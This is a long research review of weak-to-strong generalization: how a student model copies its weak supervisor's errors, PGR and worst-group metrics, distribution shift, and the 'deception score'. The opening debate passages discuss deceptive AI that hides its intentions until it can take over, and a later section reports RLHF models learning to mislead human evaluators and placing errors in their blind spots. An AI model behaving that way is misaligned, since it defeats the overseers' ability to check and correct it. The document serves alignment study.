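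In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky replied that even if AI develops gradually, lessons from failures that people survive must still apply to a situation in which "failure kills the observer". Another commenter described how a gap between the two situations could open despite gradual progress. Deceptive AI systems might be able to hide their intentions at a much lower level of ability than they would need to take over. Researchers could then study only the systems that can't yet hide their intentions, which might differ from later ones in important ways.

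Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has also debated this with Yudkowsky. Shlegeris doesn't think a difference between test conditions and real ones proves much by itself. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so it depends on which differences matter. He agrees that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about an AI system that is working against its developers, since it might wait to act until it has the power to succeed. If a system isn't working against them, he sees much less reason to expect things to go wrong once it has that power.

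Yudkowsky answers that many things would change at once. In his illustration, two dozen conditions differ between the survivable situation and the deadly one. Developers observe early signs of 12 and think of six more, but six take them by surprise, and a third of their solutions then fail. He considers this fatal. Another participant objected that the remaining two thirds might be plenty if the safeguards back each other up. With three independent safeguards, each with a one-in-three chance of failing, the chance of disaster is about 70% if all three have to work but about 4% if one is enough. However, safeguards trained on labels from the same weak supervisor may not be independent, because they could all have learned the same systematic error.

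In another exchange with Barak, a participant raised the objection most relevant to average scores, arguing that current methods make severe failures less likely without limiting how severe they can be. Average accuracy improves when failures become rarer, but the improvement does not measure how large the remaining failures are. In Christiano's formula, ρ stays the same. Barak replied that he would still expect many bad outcomes before an extinction-level one, with the harm growing roughly exponentially.

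*Continuity Assumptions* traces many disagreements about AI safety to differing intuitions about whether the world changes continuously or in jumps, and notes that a steep but continuous slope looks like a cliff from a distance. The difference may not matter much to developers who rely on retraining, because the risk depends on how much the possible damage can grow during the delay k. If retraining takes a week, people have time to react when the possible damage grows tenfold in a year, but may not when it grows tenfold in a week.

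### Criticism of PGR itself

Applying the security-minded objection to PGR is largely an inference from broader arguments that are not about PGR. Yudkowsky's item 20 concerns human feedback in general, and the debate over gradual failure concerns how far any alignment test can be trusted. Le and colleagues did supplement PGR with other measures, but their results illustrate a problem with tiny gaps that is unrelated to high stakes.

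Burns and colleagues, who introduced PGR, come close to making the objection. They ask for "extremely high reliability", which they don't expect benchmark results to establish. They also want to know precisely when and why a method works, how different kinds of bias in weak labels affect the student, and whether researchers can estimate its errors without correct labels. They use PGR to compare methods and don't propose a safety threshold for it.

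The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists "average case" as the "target case" for weak-to-strong generalization. This probably refers to how difficult alignment turns out to be, not to average accuracy, so it is weak evidence that the field has settled for averages. The review also lists quantifying where weak oversight "breaks" as an aim of this research. An overall PGR is not enough for this, because researchers also need to know which inputs the student gets wrong.

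## Which supervisor mistakes the student copies

Random label errors tend to cancel out in training, but a network can learn errors that follow a pattern, such as reading every 1 with a long upstroke as a 7. As Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a weak supervisor's errors come from the model mislabeling certain inputs, not from a separate source of random noise. Such an error still acts like random noise if the student can't find the pattern behind it, so whether the student copies it depends on both models.

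### Equal accuracy, different kinds of mistake

Burns and colleagues tested the two extremes on a dataset of science questions. They trained simple linear classifiers on the internal features that a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for each question. The supervisors could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features. The student had access to all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor's answers exactly, and it did little better than its supervisors. The researchers then trained the student on correct labels, with some flipped at random to match the accuracy of the supervisors' labels (between 57.6% and 84.5%). This time the student became substantially more accurate than the labels it had learned from.

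They also added random flips to the 300-feature supervisor's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had learned the systematic errors but not the random ones.

The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor predictor of what a student will learn. In a further test, the researchers made several sets of labels with the same error rate. They flipped labels at random in one set. In the others, they flipped labels on the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions where the ceiling model was least confident, or those where it was most confidently right. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students learned the errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. With random flips, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

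In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, so the student could match the supervisor's labels just by reading that sentence. Average PGR with plain fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed some improvement.

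### How much real students copy

In the main experiments, nobody designed the supervisors' mistakes, so Burns and colleagues had to measure how many the students copied. They first measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the two must agree on some wrong answers, as student A and its supervisor did in the earlier example. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in language tasks, chess and reward modelling, for models of all sizes.

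For the language tasks and reward models, the researchers then split agreement according to whether the supervisor was right. This is more informative, because a good student should agree with its supervisor's right answers and disagree with the wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, the two rates determine the student's accuracy:

student's accuracy = W × (agreement where the supervisor is right) + (1 − W) × (1 − agreement where it is wrong)

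W is the supervisor's accuracy. Student A agreed with all of the supervisor's right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones, so the student's accuracy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.375, or 0.75.

Copying increases as training goes on. The accuracy of the reward models usually rose throughout training when student and supervisor were close in size, but when the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the student had seen all of the training data once. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises examples that it sees repeatedly, whereas this student was still seeing new examples and got worse because it was learning to predict its supervisor's errors. Using correct labels to stop training at the best point improved PGR by about 5 percentage points for reward models and 15 for language tasks, compared with training to the end.

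The confidence loss, which mixes the student's own predictions into its training target, substantially reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mostly on questions where the supervisor was wrong. In a few cases the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor's, although it had trained only on the supervisor's labels. But the loss strengthens whatever answer the student already favors, without identifying which labels are wrong, so it presumably helps only where the student's answer is better than the supervisor's.

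### Larger students copy less

The strongest evidence for optimism is that larger students consistently copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This happened even though larger models can fit more complicated patterns, including another model's errors, and the students were trained to match their supervisors' answers without early stopping. The trend was clearest on the questions that the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when Burns and colleagues used the models' probabilities instead of their final answers. Earlier research on training one model to imitate another also found that models are surprisingly bad at matching each other's predictions, even when they are large enough to do so. If the trend continued, a wider gap between supervisor and student would make the supervisor's mistakes less of a problem.

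Burns and colleagues are cautious about extending this result to human supervisors. Their students had fairly little fine-tuning data and had not learned in pretraining to imitate small language models, whereas future models may be able to imitate people easily. The test that included the supervisor's opinion in the question shows how badly a student can perform when its supervisor is easy to predict.

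The measurements also don't show which mistakes the students copied. Suppose a student repeats 30% of its supervisor's mistakes. It might repeat about 30% of the mistakes on every kind of input, or all of the mistakes on one kind and few of the others. The agreement rates would be the same in both cases, but in the second the student would fail systematically on that kind of input.

### When student and supervisor share mistakes

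Goel and colleagues measured copying in smaller, openly available models. They paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) and trained the 12 pairs on 15 of the original language tasks with the confidence loss. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5% afterwards, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors and 86.3% for the ceiling models. These averages give a PGR of about 0.46.

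The trained students repeated the supervisor's mistake on 28.1% of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. The ceiling model is the same model as the student, but trained on correct labels. The students answered the other 71.9% of these questions correctly. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the students were right only 42.2% of the time.

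Goel and colleagues also asked whether the similarity between the two models' mistakes before training could predict how much the student would gain. They measured similarity with a score that extends error consistency by using the probability a model assigns to each answer. The more similar the supervisor and student were on a task, the less the student improved over its starting accuracy, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models shrank the correlation to −0.35, which is still statistically significant. A plausible reason is that a student can correct its supervisor only where it has some tendency to answer differently. If both start with the same mistake, the weak labels reinforce it. The study can't establish this as the cause, since nobody knows how to make a model's mistakes less similar to another's without also changing its abilities.

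The same researchers compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is consistent with the finding about larger students, because Burns and colleagues compared large students with much smaller supervisors. But it may be a problem for bootstrapping, in which each model supervises a slightly larger one. A comparison between AI models can't show whether people and advanced models will share mistakes.

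### When disagreement guarantees a gain

Researchers need correct labels to count copied mistakes, but they can measure disagreement between student and supervisor without any. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions disagreement guarantees an improvement of at least the same size. They consider tasks in which the models predict numbers:

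student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

Error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the true values. Disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's.

The result requires the functions the student can learn to form a convex set, which means that the student can also learn any weighted average of two of them. The set is convex, for example, if training changes only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. The true function must also be in the set, and training must find the function in the set that best fits the supervisor's predictions over all inputs.

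The proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between the functions. Training moves the student to the point in its set that is closest to the supervisor, and the truth is also in that set. At the student's point, the angle between the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them, and rearranging gives the inequality.

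This guarantee holds on average but not necessarily on every input. Suppose the true value is 0 on ten inputs, the supervisor predicts 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth, and the student can learn only a constant. The constant that best fits the supervisor's predictions is their mean, 0.9, so the student is off by 0.9 on the tenth input, where the supervisor was correct.

| | Nine inputs where the supervisor is wrong | One input where it is right | Average |
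|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's squared error | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Student's squared error | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Squared disagreement | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

All the conditions hold, and the average error falls by exactly the disagreement between student and supervisor, from 0.90 to 0.81. But on the one input the supervisor got right, the error rises from 0 to 0.81. Most of the disagreement that guarantees the improvement comes from this input, where the student was wrong to disagree.

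PGR is only 0.10 in this example, but the same failure can occur when PGR is very high. Suppose there are 990 more inputs, all common, whose true value is also 0, and the supervisor predicts 1 on half of them and −1 on the other half. A student that learns one constant for the common inputs and another for the original ten will learn 0 and 0.9, respectively. Average squared error falls from 0.999 for the supervisor to 0.0081 for the student, which gives a PGR of 0.99. Yet squared error on the input that the supervisor got right still rises from 0 to 0.81.

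In practice the conditions hold only approximately. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students that can get close to the true function but not reach it, and that see a limited number of weak labels. This version adds error terms, some of which shrink so slowly that halving them takes 16 times as many labels. In experiments on artificial data, properties of molecules, essay scores and French reviews, the student's gain over its supervisor was close to its disagreement with that supervisor. The researchers also tried choosing between eight supervisors by subtracting the disagreement from each supervisor's error and taking the lowest result. This method found the best supervisor on two of three molecular datasets. On the third, it picked one whose student had an error of 5.00, when the best available was 3.84. Some of the calculated limits on the student's error were negative,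 which is impossible for a squared error, so the extra terms mattered.

Disagreement isn't always a good sign. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student had lost. Their theorems also don't cover classification. The researchers expect the general principle to carry over, but acknowledge that the kind of disagreement may matter there. Student B illustrates why it would, since it was wrong on 25 of the 65 questions where it disagreed with its supervisor.

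### Errors the student can and cannot represent

The ten-input example also shows how a student can remove part of its supervisor's error. The supervisor's error is 1 on nine inputs and 0 on the last. This is the sum of a constant 0.9, which the student can learn, and a remainder of 0.1 on the nine inputs and −0.9 on the last, which it can't. The constant part has an average square of 0.81 and becomes the student's error. The remainder has an average square of 0.09 and disappears. But the remainder includes the supervisor's correct exception, and a student that can't represent an exception loses it whether or not it is correct.

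*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) builds a general theory on this kind of split. In its main case, the student finds the best fit among functions that are linear in a fixed set of features. The student's error is then the error it would have with correct labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. The rest of the supervisor's error has no effect on the student.

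Their simplest example compares two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, made up of a component of size 4 and a component of size 1. (The list of these sizes is the error spectrum, so the spectra are equal too.) The student's error with correct labels is 2 in both situations. The situations differ only in which component the student can represent.

| | Student can represent the smaller component | Student can represent the larger component |
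|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' error | 5 | 5 |
| Part the student inherits | 1 | 4 |
| Ceiling's error | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error | 3 | 6 |
| PGR | 0.67 | −0.33 |

A more accurate supervisor can therefore produce a worse student. Suppose another supervisor has an error of 2, all of which the same student can represent. The student's error would be 2 + 2, or 4, which is higher than the 3 in the first column, where the supervisor's error is 5.

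Unlabelled data can't show which supervisor is better. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisor predictions and trained students, but different true answers. Training on the first supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. Without any correct labels, any method for deciding whether the training helped must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. A few correct labels can help, because they are needed only to choose between supervisors, not to train a student on the whole task.

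The theory covers only squared error and students that respond linearly to their labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network. All the experiments use artificial data. In one, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisor's errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how large the difference is in practice.

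### Well-connected and isolated inputs

Lang and colleagues consider similar inputs, such as an input and its paraphrase, which they call neighbours. Suppose the supervisor labels one input wrongly but most of its neighbours correctly. If the student tends to treat neighbours alike, it can't copy the mistake without also getting the neighbours wrong. That would make it fit the supervisor's labels worse overall, so it does better to ignore the wrong one. The same reasoning applies to inputs the supervisor doesn't label, because the student can extend the answers it has learned for their neighbours.

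The researchers express this as a condition called expansion, with a strength c. For correcting labels, the condition concerns how many wrongly labelled inputs are neighbours of correctly labelled ones. If c is 0.8, any set containing 10% of the correctly labelled inputs must have more than 8% of the wrongly labelled inputs as neighbours, provided the set is large enough for the condition to apply. The higher c is, the lower their theorem's upper limit on the student's error.

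Lang and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews, using a very crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counted words could match these labels perfectly by counting the same two words, and would then learn nothing about other reviews. Their student was instead a linear classifier trained on the features of a pretrained language model. To measure expansion, they had other language models paraphrase the reviews.

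| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Supervisor's error on labelled reviews | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on labelled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on the better-connected negative reviews, but was slightly less accurate than its supervisor on the positive ones. If the labelled reviews were split equally between the two classes, the student's average error would still be lower, at 19.5% compared with the supervisor's 22%. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. The supervisor also made three times as many mistakes on positive reviews as on negative ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expansion. On reviews with no label, the student did much better than guessing for both classes.

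The theorems guarantee little about inputs with few correctly labelled neighbours, so the student could fail on them. It could also fail on small groups of inputs, because the expansion condition doesn't apply to sets below a chosen size, and the limit on the student's error for unlabelled inputs can never be lower than that size. If the threshold is 1% of these inputs, the student could be wrong on an entire isolated group that makes up 1% of them. The most general version requires only that the student treats most inputs like most of their neighbours, so every ordinary input could have a close neighbour on which the student fails. The theorems also assume that the supervisor is right more than half of the time on each part of the data they cover, which wouldn't hold for the password code in the earlier example.

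Checking the condition also requires correct labels to identify which weak labels are wrong. Even with correct labels, the researchers could only search for poorly connected sets by trial and error, because finding the worst one is computationally intractable.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and attributes the useful connections to "overlap" data points, which contain both a pattern that the weak supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can. For example, a review might contain the word "incredible" along with subtler praise. The supervisor labels the review correctly because of that word, and the student can learn from the label what the subtler praise means, then recognise such praise in reviews that the supervisor couldn't judge. The student has no such examples for kinds of input that have nothing in common with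 those the supervisor labels correctly.

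## Small groups and worst-group accuracy

A supervisor can be wrong about a whole kind of input because it relies on a clue that usually works. The standard example comes from image recognition. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) showed that recognition systems could identify cows in Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified cows on beaches. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) turned this into a thought experiment in which most photographed cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a neural network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

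The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* defines as one that people don't expect to hold in the future as it did in the past. A model that relies on it loses little average accuracy as long as cows on sand are rare.

### Scoring the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured such failures in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by sorting inputs into groups by correct label and misleading clue. Cows and camels would form four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, however small. Unlike group PGR, it involves no comparison with a supervisor or a ceiling.

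Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by putting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. A standard network trained on correct labels classified 97.3% of test images correctly overall, but only 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos with few blond men, a standard network trained to recognise hair colour scored 94.8% overall and 41.1% in its worst group. Both networks classified nearly all of their training images correctly, even in the worst group, so the low worst-group accuracy appeared only on new images.

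The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the CelebA network with a much stronger penalty on large weights, average accuracy rose to 95.8% and worst-group accuracy fell to 37.8%. When they kept the penalty but trained the network to reduce its loss on whichever group was doing worst, average accuracy was 93.5% and worst-group accuracy was 86.7%. A developer who compared only average accuracy would have chosen the first model, which misclassified most of its worst group.

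Larger models may rely less on such clues. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that increasing the size of pretrained models improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and a language task, and did not reduce it on CelebA. This is encouraging for strong students, although these models learned from correct labels.

### When supervisor and student see different mixes

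Liu and colleagues studied what happens when the labels come from a weak supervisor. They use "minority group" to mean the inputs on which the clue is misleading. This group can make up a different share of the labelled data that the supervisor learns from than of the unlabelled data that it then labels for the student. Developers often can't change the supervisor's data, but they may have some choice over the student's.

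The theory covers models that predict numbers and train only a linear layer on top of fixed features. The supervisor and the student can both represent the true answer exactly. They make errors because the supervisor was trained on a limited number of noisy labels, and the student can do better because it represents the groups more simply. For example, a model whose features already encode where cows live needs few features to tell a typical cow photo from an unusual one.

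The formulas are simplest when the two models represent the groups in completely unrelated ways and the student has a very large number of weak labels. Leaving out a factor that both errors share, they are:

supervisor's error = m + d(T − L)²

student's error = 1 + d(U − L)²

L, U and T are the minority group's shares of the labelled data, the unlabelled data and the test data. The number m is at least 2 and larger if the supervisor uses more features to represent the groups. The number d measures how far apart the groups are in the supervisor's representation.

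If U equals L, the student's error is 1 and the supervisor's is at least 2, so the student always improves on its supervisor. Liu and colleagues prove that the student also improves in their more general setting when the shares match and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student's error grows with the square of the difference, and more weak labels can't remove that added error.

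A fitted line is most reliable near the middle of the data used to fit it, and small errors in its slope matter more further away. The supervisor is likewise most reliable on a population like the one it learned from. A student that can't reproduce how the supervisor's errors vary between groups learns roughly the average of those errors over its own data. That average is smallest when each group's share of the student's data matches its share of the supervisor's training data. If the shares differ, the errors no longer cancel out, because the supervisor is labelling a population less like the one it learned from.

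In Liu and colleagues' example of a failure, the minority group makes up 40% of the labelled data, 10% of the unlabelled data and half of the test data. If m is 2 and d is 20, the supervisor's error is 2 + 20 × 0.01 = 2.2 and the student's is 1 + 20 × 0.09 = 2.8, so the student trained on weak labels does worse than its supervisor.

This example has a flaw. Setting T to 0 or 1 should give the errors on the majority or the minority alone. The supervisor's errors are 5.2 and 9.2, while the student's error is 2.8 on both. A student that does better on each group can't do worse on an even mixture of the two. The inconsistency seems to come from a step in the proof that treats the two groups as a single population whose average shifts with the minority share. The theory may therefore describe gradual changes in a whole population better than it describes separate groups, which makes the experiments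 more important.

### Tests with ten pairs of models

Liu and colleagues formed ten supervisor-student pairs from five pretrained image models and trained only the final layer of each. They used four datasets:

- **Waterbirds**, with a minority share of 5%.
- **BFFHQ**, a set of faces in which most young people are women and most old people are men. The minority share is 0.5%.
- **BG-COCO**, which the researchers made themselves by placing most cats indoors and most dogs outdoors. The minority share is 5%.
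- **ImageNet-9**, with nine kinds of object on backgrounds that match the object. The minority share is zero.

The experiments varied the minority share of the student's data and kept the minority share of the supervisor's data fixed. Because the supervisor stayed the same, any change in the student's gain over it came from a change in the student's accuracy. The table shows how many of the ten pairs changed in the direction the theory predicts.

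| Dataset | Supervisor's data balanced, student's minority share raised: gain rose (average / worst group) | Supervisor's data unbalanced, student's minority share raised to 50%: gain fell (average / worst group) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 / 10 | 7 / 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 / 9 | 8 / 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 / 10 | 8 / 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 / not defined | 9 / not defined |

With a balanced supervisor, more minority examples usually helped. This is expected, because a student trained on almost no examples of cows on sand can learn the shortcut from its own data even if every label is right.

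The results with an unbalanced supervisor are more surprising. On average across the pairs, students beat their supervisors on all four datasets when their own data was equally unbalanced, but the gain shrank as the students' data became more balanced. A likely reason is that balancing adds many examples of the kind that the supervisor often gets wrong. Suppose the supervisor labels 95% of typical photos correctly but only 40% of unusual ones. If unusual photos make up 5% of the student's data, about 8% of all labels are wrong. If they make up half, about 33% are wrong, and most of these errors follow a pattern that the student can learn. Collecting more varied data for the student could therefore backfire unless the supervisor also improves.

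Average and worst-group accuracy moved in the same direction when averaged over the pairs, but not always within individual pairs. For example, on BFFHQ with a balanced supervisor, average accuracy rose for all ten pairs but worst-group accuracy rose for only nine. Six comparisons have counts for both measures. In five of them, the number of pairs that followed the prediction differed by one between the two measures, so at least one pair followed it on one measure but not the other.

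These experiments probably understate how far the measures can diverge, because every group makes up an equal share of the test set. With four equal groups, a fall of 20 points in one group lowers the average by 5 points. If waterbirds on land were as rare in the test set as in Sagawa and colleagues' training data, the same fall would lower the average by about 0.2 points.

### Retraining on confident examples

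Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy for mismatched data. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they train the student again on the weak labels for only the examples on which it is most confident. They measure confidence from the student's predicted probabilities, so the method doesn't need a record of which group each example belongs to.

The second round of training uses a loss that is more forgiving of wrong labels:

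loss = (1 − P^q) / q

Here, p is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the new loss becomes cross-entropy. If the student gives a weak label a probability of 1%, cross-entropy is about 4.6, while the new loss with q at 0.7 is about 1.4, so a label that the student strongly disagrees with has less influence.

The next table gives the average improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training. The figures are relative, so an increase in accuracy from 50% to 55% would count as 10%.

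| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, unbalanced student data (average / worst group) | Unbalanced supervisor, balanced student data (average / worst group) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3% / 10.1% | 7.7% / 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% / 4.1% | 3.1% / 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% / 11.8% | 4.5% / 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% / not defined | 11.2% / not defined |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 cases. On Waterbirds the method also beat the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues on both measures.

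When the supervisor is unbalanced, the examples on which the student is most confident come almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all of them have correct labels. Selecting them for retraining removes most of the minority examples, which makes the student's data more like the supervisor's. Yet retraining on all of the Waterbirds examples gave worst-group accuracy 8.6 points lower and average accuracy 4.8 points lower than retraining on the selected ones. The student did better on the minority group when retraining left out most of that group's examples, presumably because the supervisor had mislabelled so many of them.

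The method needs some knowledge of the problem. When the supervisor was unbalanced, Liu and colleagues kept at most 60% of the examples so that the selection would favour the majority group. Someone who didn't know where the imbalance lay would have less reason to set that limit. Discarding minority examples also can't teach the student about a group it doesn't already understand from pretraining.

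### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

A change in the minority group's share of the data is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested larger shifts. The supervisor was AlexNet, which was trained on ordinary photos and then labeled photos with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise.

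PGR was about 74% on uncorrupted photos. In one version of the experiment, it fell to 44% on photos with altered colour saturation and to −9% on photos that looked as if taken through frosted glass. Averaged over two versions, students did worse than their supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption.

Jeon and colleagues found similar problems with natural shifts, using wildlife photos from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from new periods. Ordinary weak-to-strong training had an average PGR of only 1.8% on these three datasets. PGR was higher on text. It ranged from 11% to 50% for three pairs of language models on product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, although the smallest of the three accuracy gains was less than half a percentage point.

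Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first learns from examples on which all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each one. With three supervisors, RAVEN raised average PGR on the image datasets from 1.8% to 16.1%. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, even though it had no correct labels to compare them with. But a supervisor's weight doesn't change from input to input, so the student can't rely on one supervisor for one group and a different supervisor for another. Jeon and colleagues tried separate weights for each input and got worse results. They evaluate RAVEN by its average performance on each dataset, not by its performance on the worst hospital or camera location.

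### Fairness between groups

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, asked whether a student inherits its supervisor's fairness. Their main experiments used language models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. In the fairness task, the models used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared how often the models predicted a high income for men and for women.

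With ordinary training, the difference between the sexes was about the same for student and supervisor. Adding a fairness penalty to the supervisor's training made both models fairer, but the student was no fairer than its supervisor. The student became fairer than its supervisor only when its own training included the penalty too. Across the experiments on fairness and on deliberately altered inputs, such penalties lowered accuracy by at most 1.5%.

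Equal rates of positive predictions don't guarantee good worst-group accuracy, because a model can predict high incomes equally often for men and women while choosing the wrong people in one or both groups. The study does show that average performance can improve without reducing a difference between groups. Work on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model that is often larger, gives another reason to test the student separately. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that a student may amplify the bias that remains in a partly debiased teacher.

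### Choosing the groups

Worst-group accuracy depends on someone choosing the right groups before the test. Pham and colleagues describe a medical case in which the right groups were hard to foresee. Models for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had learned to recognise chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. They did poorly on patients who had not yet been treated, for whom a diagnosis mattered most. Splitting the results by age or sex might not have exposed the problem. Even when researchers know about a shortcut, the groups may be unclear. Liu and colleagues give no worst-group figures for ImageNet-9 because its random backgrounds don't form well-defined groups.

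Small groups also make the score noisy. BFFHQ has at most 198 test images per group, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. Differences of 3 or 4 points on that dataset are convincing only if they recur across many pairs and training runs.

Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments that train only the final layer of an image classifier with one known shortcut. Language models that review code or judge long answers may rely on many shortcuts, and their developers may not know any of them.

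## Errors where the supervisor is unsure

Evaluators can use the supervisor's confidence to pick out risky inputs without choosing groups in advance, even when nobody knows which shortcuts the models use. If a supervisor gives "safe" a probability of 52%, its label carries almost no information about the right answer. These inputs are the supervisor's blind spots. In an experiment, evaluators can still find the student's mistakes on them by checking the answer key, but a human supervisor who couldn't judge an input is unlikely to notice that the student has judged it wrongly.

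Training on human approval may push errors into regions where the supervisor is unsure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) that such training removes the errors reviewers notice, leaving mostly errors they are unlikely to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar effect in tests with human evaluators, including experienced programmers. RLHF made the models better at misleading these evaluators, so some of the apparent improvement wasn't real.

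A student can do well even where its supervisor gives no guidance, which Lang and colleagues call coverage expansion. Their film-review student did well on reviews that the supervisor had left unlabelled. An older theoretical limit on the student's error counted every unlabelled input as a mistake, so it couldn't explain such results.

When the supervisor is unsure, the outcome depends on what guides the student instead. With the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, the student's existing leaning does. For the largest students, the loss turns a weak label of exactly 50% into a training target of either 12.5% or 87.5%, depending on which answer the student already favors, so training makes the student confident where its supervisor is not.

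### When a second goal competes with the weak labels

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, studied what happens when another training goal conflicts with the supervisor's labels. The main goal was harmlessness, and on each test item the models had to prefer the less harmful of two responses to a prompt. The researchers trained one student on weak labels alone. A second also received a reward for harmful choices whenever it was already leaning towards one. A third learned from the weak labels and 4,000 examples of helpful responses, a goal that can conflict with harmlessness because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request may also be the most harmful.

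The second and third students got some items wrong that the first had got right. Yang and colleagues call these losses the "conflict tax". To find out where they fell, the researchers trained both the supervisor and the strong ceiling on correct labels and counted an item as known to a model if it gave the right response a probability of at least 75%. All other items counted as unknown, including those on which the model was confidently wrong. The measure is then:

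deception score = lost items known to the ceiling but not to the supervisor / all lost items

If the second goal caused the student to lose 100 correct answers, and 40 of them were on items that only the ceiling model answered correctly, the score would be 0.4.

In the reward-modelling experiments, the supervisors were GPT-2 models and the largest student had 6.7 billion parameters. All the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. Scores were higher with a more capable student or a less capable supervisor. The pattern was similar when the researchers trained language models directly on the supervisor's choices, without its probabilities, and when they varied the 75% threshold between 70% and 85%. Each result comes from a single training run.

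The score rises partly because a more capable model knows more items, including more that the supervisor doesn't know. If the losses fell on items at random, the score would roughly equal that category's share of the items. A positive score is therefore weak evidence that losses concentrate there, although Yang and colleagues treat it as enough to establish the phenomenon. Their better evidence is that the score grew faster than the category for the students of GPT-2-XL.

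Losses could concentrate in this way without any strategy by the student. In one example, the prompt asks for ways to steal electricity. The ceiling gave the harmless response a probability of 99%, and the supervisor gave it 43%. The student trained on weak labels alone gave it 53%, which was only narrowly right. Adding the helpfulness data lowered the probability to 30%, and the item counted as a loss. A competing goal will tend to flip the closest decisions first, and weak labels may leave the student's decisions close on the items its supervisor couldn't judge.

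Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the student may know what its supervisor doesn't know. They also looked for the effect without a competing goal, by comparing the student trained on weak labels with the ceiling. The share of losses in the same category again rose with the capability gap. But the supervisor's wrong labels are all on items it doesn't know, so copying its labels would produce losses there too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

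Bootstrapping put one intermediate model between the supervisor and the final student, Mistral-7B. This improved the student's accuracy and gave consistently lower deception scores than direct supervision, though the scores remained well above zero. The intermediate model may have helped because it was confident on some of the items where the supervisor was unsure.

### Confident mistakes in blind spots

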